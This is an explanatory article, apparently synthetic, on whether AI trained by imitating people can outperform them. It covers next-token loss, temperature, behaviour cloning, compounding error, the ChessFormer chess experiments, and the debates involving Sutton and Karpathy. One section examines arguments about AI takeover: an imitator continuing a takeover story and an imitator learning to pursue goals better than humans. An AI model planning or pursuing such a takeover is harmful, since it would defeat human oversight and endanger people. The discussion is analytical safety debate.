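# Can AI that learns by imitating people outperform them, and is its output original?

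## What imitation and superhuman performance mean

In imitation learning, developers record what a source said or did, then adjust an AI system until its behaviour resembles the record. The source is usually a person, such as a writer, driver or chess player, but sometimes another program. The process doesn't score behaviour for being true or successful. Large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, are first trained this way on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can outperform the people it copies and whether anything it produces counts as original. Some of this disagreement is about words, since "trained on human data" and "superhuman" each have several meanings.

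### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In training, the model receives the beginning of a real passage and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the opening "The quick brown fox". The continuation "jumps" counts as right only because it comes next in the training data.

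The training procedure then charges the model a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a passage of $T$ tokens the penalties add up to

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

The penalty for "jumps" would be about 10.4 for a model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and 0.69 for one that gave "jumps" a probability of one half. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this penalty over the data, and training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to lower it.

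A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose that of every 100 people who write "the capital of Australia is", 70 continue with Canberra and 30 with Sydney, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which they will write. A model that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 on each of the 30 Sydneys. The second model scores worse even though it is more accurate about geography, and the best possible imitator would answer Sydney 30% of the time.

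Researchers in robotics and game-playing call the same procedure behaviour cloning, with steering commands or chess moves in place of tokens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the two training objectives are the same if choosing the next token counts as an action. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe the goal of imitation learning as matching the distribution of an "expert", which is the field's usual word for whoever is being imitated, even a weak chess player.

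To produce text, software picks one token using the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer passage. Small errors can therefore build up, much as a driving system that copies a human may drift slowly off the road, and an imitator can perform much worse than its source. Rohatgi and colleagues link this problem to models that lack the capacity to represent the source exactly. For models that have that capacity, they give a limit on how far the expected quality of the output can fall below the source's, and this limit shrinks as the amount of data grows.

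### Temperature

Computing the probabilities is one step and picking a token is another, and a setting called temperature governs the second. The usual rule at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Take three candidate tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Temperature 1 leaves them alone. At temperature 0.5 they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and at temperature 2 they flatten to 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. As the temperature approaches zero the likeliest token takes everything, which practitioners call greedy decoding. (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write a slightly different rule, but the two agree in the limit of zero temperature, and that limit is what their argument turns on.)

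Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates, and it provides no information about which one is correct. In the Australian example, a low temperature turns a model that is right 70% of the time into one that is always right. If 70 of the 100 writers had believed the answer was Sydney, the same setting would have made the model always wrong.

### What developers add after imitation

A judge here means anything that scores outputs independently of how likely a person was to produce them. Examples include the result of a chess game, a program that checks proofs, and a person who rates answers. Next-token prediction has no judge, but today's language models are trained with one at a later stage.

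The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how pre-training on a huge mass of data produces a "base model", which post-training then refines. Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective dataset. This fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, still counts it as imitation, even when the model is copying answers that paid writers composed for the purpose.

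Reinforcement learning is different, because it makes outputs more likely when a judge scores them well. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe it as a "guess-and-check procedure". The model attempts a problem one or more times, a reward function scores the attempts, and the model trains on them, with each one weighted by its score. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Elsewhere it often comes from people's ratings, but learning from ratings is not the same as imitating people. Cunningham points out that the target has moved from how people write answers to how they rate them, and many people can recognise a good summary that they could not have written. But Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a rater who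 scores a plan before anyone has tried it limits the system, because it cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

A small experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues shows how imitation and reinforcement learning can have different effects. The task was parity, which means finding the product of a string of values that are each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples worked out the running product one value at a time, and the rest gave only the final answer. Every example was correct. After next-token prediction alone, the model sampled at temperature 1 wrote out the working about a quarter of the time and got those cases right. Otherwise it guessed, for an overall accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. With greedy decoding, accuracy dropped to 50%, because the short form was more common. During reinforcement learning, attempts that included the working succeeded more often,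 so the model became more likely to produce them, and greedy accuracy rose to 100% after comparatively few further examples. Reinforcement learning fixed a shortfall left by imitation, but the model had only caught up with its error-free source.

"Trained on human data" and "trained only by imitation" are therefore different claims. Nearly every language model in use fits the first description, but very few fit the second. The gap has been widening, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. When a current chatbot does something remarkable, that is evidence about the combination of methods behind it and only weak evidence about imitation. Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, complicates the distinction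 further. The student may learn only by imitation, even if the teacher it copies learned from a judge that scored its outputs.

### Better than whom?

In its weakest sense, "superhuman" could mean better than each source in the training data. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and define it as earning a strictly higher average reward than the best single expert who generated the data. One of their chess models was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and played at around 1,500, which is better than any of those players but still worse than many other people.

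Being better than any living person is a much taller order, and it still need not involve knowing anything new. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, helped to create an examination called Humanity's Last Exam, which pits models against top human experts. Someone who scored full marks across all its subjects would outdo everybody alive, yet for each question there was already somebody who knew the answer. Going beyond everything humanity knows would take something like a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. (The boundary is a little blurry, since a result may follow from published facts that no one has yet put together.)

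Silver and Sutton address all of this in a single paragraph. They write that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level" but probably cannot achieve "superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They add that existing human data cannot capture new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond present human understanding. This last point gives some reason to doubt that imitation can exceed all human knowledge, but no reason to think that an imitator must stay below the individual people it learned from, or below the best of them.

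### Four grades of superhuman

Cunningham offers a more exact scale. For a question $q$, $a(q)$ is the correct answer, $\bar{a}(q)$ is the machine's answer and $\hat{a}_i(q)$ is the answer of person $i$ out of $n$. The machine's error is $E[(a-\bar{a})^2]$, where $E$ is the average over questions. The machine gets a grade if its error is no larger than the quantity listed for that grade below.

- Weak, the average person's error: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$
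- Medium, the error of the averaged answer: $E\big[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2\big]$
- Strong, the error of the best person: $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$
- Super-strong, the error of whoever is best on each question: $E\big[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2\big]$

(Cunningham's own printing of the last formula takes the smallest signed difference, which would pick out the person who overshot the most. The smallest error in size is the only sensible reading.)

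Suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 10. Person A answers 10 and 16, and person B answers 16 and 10. Each is right once and off by 6 once, so each has a mean squared error of (0 + 36)/2 = 18. Averaging their answers gives 13 on both questions, which is off by 3, so the mean squared error is 9. Choosing the better answer to each question gives an error of 0. The first row of the table shows these numbers, and the other two rows use different people.

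| Answers (the truth is 10 both times) | Weak | Medium | Strong | Super-strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 16; B: 16, 10 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| A: 10, 10; B: 16, 16 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 4, 4; B: 16, 16 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

A smaller number means a grade is harder to reach. The medium grade is harder than the strong one in the first row and easier in the second, which is why Cunningham says that the two can't be ranked in general. He writes that imitation can easily reach the first three grades, by removing noise and combining expertise, while the super-strong grade would need something further, such as filling the gaps between what different people know. But by his own formula, the super-strong grade is not always the hardest. In the third row, A and B err in opposite directions, so a machine that only averages their answers gets everything right and easily reaches the super-strong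 grade.

The scale also doesn't specify who the $n$ people are. If they are the training sources, the strong grade is almost the same as what Zhang and colleagues call transcendence, except that Cunningham counts a tie and they do not. The standard is much harder to satisfy if the $n$ people are everyone alive. A claim that a system is superhuman can therefore be checked only if it specifies both a grade and a group of people.

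On some tasks, nobody can check for superhuman performance because human opinion determines the right answer. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly whatever the average reader takes it to be. A machine may be more consistent than any one reader, but it can hardly understand the sentence better than readers in general.

### Performance and originality

All four grades measure how accurate answers are, not whether they are new, so a machine can be superhuman without being original. Cunningham dates superhuman arithmetic to 1642, the year of Pascal's mechanical calculator. Such a machine may well give a product that nobody has worked out before, but it follows a procedure that its builder understood completely, and no one would credit it with a discovery.

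Zhang and colleagues put the same limit on their own chess result. Their models outperformed the players they learned from by avoiding those players' errors, and they state that this is no evidence that a model could produce novel solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

A model can also produce original work without performing well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry can produce new material in a similar style. Its poem may be worse than anything by the poets it learned from and still be one that nobody had written before. A critic has to compare the poem with existing ones to find out whether it is new, and its quality does not affect the result.

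## The argument that an imitator cannot exceed its sources

### From Lovelace to the blurry JPEG

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but it could not anticipate new truths. The engine followed instructions and did not learn from examples, but later writers have often made a similar argument about imitators, that they can produce only what people put into their training data.

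Alan Turing answered Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the paper that proposed the Turing test. He asked who could be certain that his own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teachers, or the effect of following well-known general principles. He also considered a milder version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines frequently surprised him, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the objection depended on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

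Surprising people is an easy test to pass, since a pair of dice can do it. Turing's remark about consequences is more useful. Human writing contains a huge number of facts whose joint implications nobody has worked out. A system that worked out some of them would produce something the writers did not know, using only information they had supplied. Turing's reply leaves open whether training by imitation leads a system to do this.

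Two more recent slogans express a similar idea. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, claimed that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using statistics about how they combine, without any reference to meaning. Much of the paper was about other problems, such as energy use and biased data. In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the text on the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang thought that a chatbot's invented facts arose in the same way. He also observed that the language model GPT-3 added small numbers well and large ones badly, which suggested to him that it had not worked out the rules of arithmetic.

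These claims were about meaning and fidelity, and Chiang's arithmetic example was about one model of its time. Neither is an argument that an imitator must score below its sources. Blurring can even be useful, as when astronomers average many noisy photographs of the same galaxy to get an image clearer than any single exposure.

### A proof that an exact imitator is only average

Zhang and colleagues turned the old intuition into a short proof, which they call Proposition 1, before looking for ways around it. Suppose $k$ sources wrote the training data, and let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that source $i$ gives output $y$ to input $x$. For every input, chance decides which source responds, and each source is equally likely. The frequencies in the data are then the plain average of the sources' probabilities:

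$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

An ideal imitator matches these frequencies exactly. Now let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for giving output $y$ to input $x$. The expected reward of any set of probabilities $f$ is

$$R(f) = E_x\Big[\sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\Big].$$

Each probability appears here multiplied by a fixed number and nothing else, so the formula is linear, and the reward of an average is the average of the rewards:

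$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

At least one source therefore does as well as the imitator or better.

Suppose a historian answers 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. An exact imitator of the pair answers (90 + 50)/2 = 70% of the questions in each subject correctly, so it also scores 70%. If the data also includes a third person who answers half the questions in each subject correctly, the imitator's score drops to 63.3%. The proof therefore puts an exact imitator at the average level of its sources, which is a stricter result than a ceiling at the level of the best one.

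The equal mixing of sources is probably the least realistic assumption, since people tend to write about what they know. Suppose the historian wrote 90% of the history answers in the data and the chemist wrote 90% of the chemistry answers. An exact imitator then gets history right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86% of the time, and the same for chemistry. Each of its sources still scores only 70% overall, and the imitator beats them without a judge or a change of temperature. Zhang and colleagues note that unequal weighting of the sources may make transcendence possible, but they leave the analysis to future work. A prompt can also shift the weights. The opening of a careful chemistry paper is evidence about who is writing, so a good imitator will continue it mostly as careful chemists would.

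A weaker limit still holds. An exact imitator sampled at temperature 1 can beat every source over a whole test, but on each question it can do no better than the source that is best at that question. The imitator's 86% in chemistry, for example, is below the chemist's 90%. This is true for any weights, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it.

Even this weaker ceiling applies only to inputs that occur in the training data. In chess, most positions after about move 15 have never come up before, and much the same must be true of long conversations. A new input has no record to match, so the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises, and the proof doesn't limit how well or how badly it does. Zhang and colleagues examined the internal states of their chess model and found that it grouped positions partly by which side was winning, although nobody had given it an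 evaluation of any position. They take this as a sign that it applies what it learned to unfamiliar positions. Generalisation can also produce errors that no human player would make. Their model sometimes proposed illegal moves, and they counted the game as lost if five attempts produced no legal move.

Low-temperature sampling avoids the proof's conclusion more directly, because it breaks the linearity that the proof relies on. The chess models beat their sources only when the researchers sampled them this way. Finally, no real model fits its data perfectly. A model with limited capacity may learn the habits that most players share but not each player's individual errors, which could make it better than an exact copy. It may instead fail to learn the rare good moves.

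Proposition 1 is correct, and it is most useful as a checklist. When an imitator outperforms its best source, at least one of the proposition's conditions must have failed, and researchers can check which.

### Errors that compound

In the proof, no answer affects later ones. But driving a car or writing a long document takes many decisions, and each one affects the situation in which the next is made. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is false when the learner's own actions determine what it sees. The driving system that drifts off the road has this problem because the human driver it learned from never went onto the verge. Its recordings contain no example of how to get back, so each error makes a worse one more likely.

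Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step while the imitator remains in situations like those in its data, and let $T$ be the number of steps. In the worst case the imitator never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong, so that a first mistake at step $t$ costs $T - t + 1$ mistakes in total. The expected number then satisfies

$$\text{expected mistakes} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

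which grows in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, an imitator whose mistakes had no consequences would make 0.1 mistakes on average. One that never recovered would make about 4.9. Over 200 steps the figures are 0.2 and about 18.8, so doubling the length doubles the first number and nearly quadruples the second.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds and gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. The learner could then make mistakes while the expert was still there to show how to recover. They reported better performance on two video games, a kart race in which the system copied a human and a Mario game in which it copied a near-optimal planning program. The remedy is hard to apply to a system that learns from a billion old web pages, because it needs an expert during training and the people who wrote the pages are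 not available.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra reworked the analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that the quadratic growth can often be avoided. The older approach counts the share of individual steps at which the imitator and the expert differ. Given $n$ recorded runs and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), training can keep that share to about $\log|\Pi|/n$, but the analysis then multiplies it by the number of steps, which adds a factor for length. The new analysis instead counts the runs in which the two differ at any step. Until they first differ, both pass through the same situations, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is in control. The imitator's shortfall in reward is at most that chance multiplied by the total reward at stake. Training on the log loss, the same penalty that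 developers use for language models, keeps the chance for the entire run to about $\log|\Pi|/n$, with no factor for length.

If the total reward is fixed, a longer task is no harder to learn by imitation. But if reward accumulates at every step, the imitator's shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, rather than to the square of that length.

This guarantee holds only if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the candidate policies include the expert's, and the model uses the same parameters at every step. Language models meet the last condition, but people don't meet the first, because they vary what they write. For variable experts, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless no single action matters very much. This can happen even when the learner may consult the expert throughout. When the model can't represent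 the expert exactly, length can multiply the remaining error. Rohatgi and colleagues later proved that a learner with unlimited computing time could avoid this amplification. Efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a limit, which the researchers call the next-token prediction barrier.

Foster and his co-authors also ran experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make a simulated figure walk and to play the Atari game Beamrider, then trained new networks to imitate them. The gap between the imitators' performance and their sources' did not grow as the runs got longer. It did grow on a language-like task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings require a more complex rule. In all of these tests, the imitator had the same architecture as its source, so it could represent the source's behavior. This can't be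 guaranteed for a language model that imitates people.

Compounding error is therefore a real hazard on long tasks, and its size depends on the model and the source. These bounds also do not show that an imitator cannot exceed its source, because they all limit only how far it may fall *below* that source.

### No feedback and no ground truth

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an imitator never finds out whether it was right, a problem that fitting the data more closely cannot fix. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they imagine training a system on the human thought of earlier periods. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits if its material came from 5,000 years ago, or Newton's mechanics if it came from 300 years ago. People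 moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Without such grounding, Silver and Sutton write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Like the point about new theorems, this example is about going beyond everything humanity knows. A model trained on the writings of 1700 might still have known more physics than most people at the time, or reasoned more consistently than any of them.

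Sutton made a broader case in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described large language models as "mimicking people" and denied that they have a model of the world. He said they can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. He also argued that next-token prediction provides no goal, and that without a goal nothing counts as better or worse: "There's no right thing to say." In his view, such a system cannot have prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth and the training never defines what the truth is.

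Patel suggested that next-token prediction was what Sutton was asking for, since the model makes a prediction and adjusts when the outcome is a surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, what the system *should say*, and not the world's response to an action. This is true of a transcript of somebody's opinions, but less clearly true of a table of measurements or a list of football results, where the next token depends on what happened rather than on what the writer wanted to say.

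Sutton is right about the training signal. A model that lowers its loss by answering "Sydney" 30% of the time is not learning which city is Australia's capital. But the data still reflects feedback that people got from the world, even though the imitator gets none itself. Engineers wrote manuals after some of their bridges had collapsed, and cooks wrote recipes after tasting the results. An imitator gets this experience second-hand and cannot check or extend it. It is therefore unlikely to make new discoveries about nature, but it may still outscore everyone it learned from, as the example of the historian and the chemist showed.

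Patel's main reply in the interview was that imitation provides a good starting point. A model trained on a large amount of text solves some hard problems some of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. He cited the systems that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton made an exception for mathematics, which he called more like "standard planning", because the system has the goal of finding a proof and only needs to work out the consequences of given assumptions. He said the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. The exception is large, because programming and other work that a computer can check would seem to fall under it too.

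Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton accepted the account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". The example gives both views some support. Copying let hunters know more than any of them could have discovered alone, but the knowledge grew because people made adjustments, some of which worked and some of which failed.

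Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded in an October 2025 post called "Animals vs Ghosts". He agreed that language models depend heavily on human data and are not the pure learners from experience that Sutton wants. But he pointed out that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already supplied most of that ability. He called pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get a system started before training it with reinforcement learning. He does not claim that imitation would be enough alone.

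Patel returned to the argument in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with a short horizon, where each episode lasts one token. The comparison describes the mechanics fairly, but it doesn't answer Sutton, because the reward in those episodes only measures agreement with a human text and so contains no information beyond that text. Patel argued more persuasively that imitation can help a model learn from ground truth later. He also granted that if language models are the first to reach general intelligence, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

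Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two restated the position in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that scale with computation eventually defeat methods built on human knowledge. He regards language models as both a success and a failure by that standard, because they used enormous amounts of computation to absorb the internet but the finite supply of human text now limits them. He also said that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge". This is consistent with his earlier remark to Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but has turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to it.

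Sutton and Javed were firmer about synthetic data, the program-generated training examples that many laboratories hope will replace the missing human text. Sutton called it a "big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He argued that somebody would first have to know what good training data for it looks like, so human expertise would remain the bottleneck, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that expertise. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world.

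Much of this is a complaint about systems that stop learning once people start to use them. Sutton stresses that a deployed model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, never change. But frozen weights are a separate limit from imitation, and his evidence about one is not evidence about the other. A developer could retrain a pure imitator every night on the day's new text, and it would keep learning while remaining an imitator. A chess program trained entirely from wins and losses stays above human level when its developers freeze its weights.

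### A safety argument that needs imitators to stay humanlike

Sutton sees likeness to people as a defect, but Cohen and Hutter find it reassuring in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably do neither.

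Taken literally, the premise that no test can tell an imitator from a person implies a performance ceiling, because such an imitator cannot reliably do things that no person can do. But the argument concludes only that the imitator won't take over the world, which requires a much weaker premise. A chess model can outplay the amateurs it copied without doing anything that would look odd from a person. Cohen and Hutter could accept that result and the 86% exam score and still keep most of their argument.

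Cohen and Hutter rely more heavily on a ceiling in answering a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator comes to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its usual end, an AI takeover. They reply that a human author could describe the takeover only in outline, and that the text would contain no plan that worked in the real world because humans cannot produce one. This reply assumes that the imitator is no better at planning than the people it copies. But an imitator that draws on a chemist for one paragraph and a military historian for the next might write a plan that none of its sources could have written alone. That is still far from a plan that would succeed, but the fact that no individual human could write a successful plan is no longer enough to rule one out.

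Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument from the AI researcher David Krueger. "Achieve this goal" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal better than any human. Cohen and Hutter answer that a good predictor has to fit all of its data, and that even painstaking human work is easy to distinguish from optimal planning. They describe the human version of means-end reasoning as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". Their answer is consistent with Proposition 1, since a model that fits the data more closely copies human mistakes more faithfully. It is less reassuring about models that fit imperfectly, which might learn the goal before they learn all the mistakes.

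Some ordinary engineering choices weaken the premise without changing the training. Low-temperature sampling makes a model more consistent than the people it copied, and so easier to tell apart from them. Developers can also run a million copies at once. Each copy might pass for a person, but no person can work as a million people, and comparing one copy with one human would not show what the group could do.

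Cohen and Hutter argue that pure imitators are safe, but they exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They consider the risk from these agents serious and want regulators to restrict them. Today's chatbots are not pure imitators either, so the argument does not carry over to them.

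## Averaging and combining many people's knowledge

A group of people can outperform its best member in several ways. Its members can vote, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the outcome. They can pass each question to whoever knows the subject. They can also pool their facts to reach a conclusion that none of them could reach alone. A model that imitates the whole group can do something like all of these without a judge. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls them skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization, respectively. In small experiments, models that imitate a group do the first two well, but they pool facts much less reliably unless they can write out their steps.

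### Cancelling errors

Suppose that many players have faced the same chess position. In 40% of the games the player found the best move, and in the other 60% the player chose one of six bad moves, each equally popular at 10%. An exact imitator sampled at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature $T$ it finds it with probability

$$\frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 6 \times 0.1^{1/T}},$$

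which is 73% at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. In effect, the players have held an election. The best move never had a majority, but its opponents split their votes six ways.

A low temperature makes the output worse when most people make the same mistake. If 40% of people chose the best move and the other 60% all chose the same bad one, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the best move's chance of being picked from 40% to 31%, and 0.25 would cut it to 16%.

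Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the general rule that an imitator beats its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if greedy decoding beats that source. Greedy decoding picks the most popular answer, so the condition holds when that answer is right often enough. As the temperature falls towards zero, the imitator's probabilities converge on the greedy choice, so its average reward converges on the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is higher than the best source's, the imitator must therefore overtake that source at some temperature above zero.

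Taking the most common answer can help even when all the answers come from one source. Proposition 3 concerns a source who knows the best answer but sometimes picks an output at random instead. Suppose there are ten possible outputs and the source picks at random 90% of the time. The source gives the best answer 10% + 9% = 19% of the time and each wrong answer 9% of the time, so a greedy imitator is always right. In the human version of this effect, which Cunningham calls the "crowd within", people often do better by averaging several of their own guesses. The effect corrects only random errors, so a greedy imitator will repeat a mistake that the source makes every time.

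When several people's choices are combined, the most common choice can be right even if each person is usually wrong. Suppose two chess players each choose the best move in a position 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, one blunders a rook and the other blunders a queen. A greedy imitator, which always plays the most common move in its training data, would always blunder if it learned from either player alone. If it learned equally from both, it would always play the best move, which would make up 40% of the data, compared with 30% for each blunder.

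Abreu and colleagues tested voting on facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's training data. The resulting network linked about 25,000 people, places and other entities through 54,500 facts, such as where somebody died. The researchers then simulated sources that each believed a random share of the true facts and a random falsehood in place of each remaining fact. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs these sources had written.

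With 100 sources who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. For a typical fact, about 20 sources gave the true answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones. Five such sources would not have been enough, because the chance that even two of them know a given fact is only 26%, so the true answer usually has no more support than any of the false ones.

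The researchers made the errors independent, which real errors often aren't. People learn from the same textbooks and repeat the same rumours.

### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on human chess games by training ChessFormer, a set of transformers with 50 million parameters each. (Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models, and large ones have thousands of times as many parameters.) The games came from Lichess, a free chess site that recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. The models processed the games as text, one character at a time. The text included the moves and the final result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500.

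Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, although the paper elsewhere puts the model capped at 1,000 nearer 1,450. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded its cap. The model capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap even at a low temperature.

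Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1,000, the researchers used Stockfish to compare its low-temperature moves with those it would have sampled at temperature 1 in the same positions. The low-temperature moves raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its play was still far from perfect, but a weak player can lose a game with one blunder, and avoiding that blunder helps more than playing slightly better everywhere else.

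Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its sources were too similar. Weak players make many different mistakes, so a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 with random errors added. The same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000, perhaps because stronger players tend to overlook the same things. To test this, the researchers examined positions that had occurred more than 100 times and found that players' choices varied less as the rating cap rose. In a separate simulation with five artificial sources, sampling at a low temperature outperformed the best source when the sources differed enough.

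The explanation is plausible, but the chess evidence for it is weak. Most middle-game positions occur only once, so the measure of variety leaves out much of the play. Two of the models ended near a rating of 1,500 and the third didn't pass it, which would also happen if a small network that isn't given the board position can't play much better than that, whatever its training data. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

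A rating of 1,500 is also far below expert play. Stockfish's weakest setting in these tests was rated about 1,550, and the grandmaster title requires 2,500 on a different but roughly comparable scale. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but in this test they did not compare the models with the people whose writing the models had learned from.

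### Averages that nobody suggested

Averaging, unlike voting, can produce an answer that nobody gave. In the earlier table of Cunningham's grades, averaging the answers of two people who erred in opposite directions was enough to reach the super-strong grade. If two people estimate a true value of 10 as 8 and 12, their average is exactly right.

Suppose one person's estimate is too low by $a$ and another's is too high by $b$, where $a$ is the smaller error. Their average is off by $(b-a)/2$, so it is closer than either estimate whenever $b$ is less than $3a$. If the true value is 10, averaging an estimate of 8 with anything between 10 and 16 gives a better estimate than 8. If both people err on the same side, the average is never better than the closer estimate. If one of them knows the answer, averaging can only make it worse. Cunningham's claim that the super-strong grade needs something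 beyond averaging is right for questions where someone knows the answer, such as the capital of Switzerland, but wrong as a general rule about estimates.

A language model doesn't take this kind of average by itself. If half its sources wrote 8 and half wrote 12, the best imitator gives each answer a probability of one half, and no sampling temperature will make it answer 10. A user would have to sample many answers and average them. By contrast, the machine in Cunningham's mathematical model produces a single best estimate instead of a set of probabilities.

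### Answering with the right specialist's knowledge

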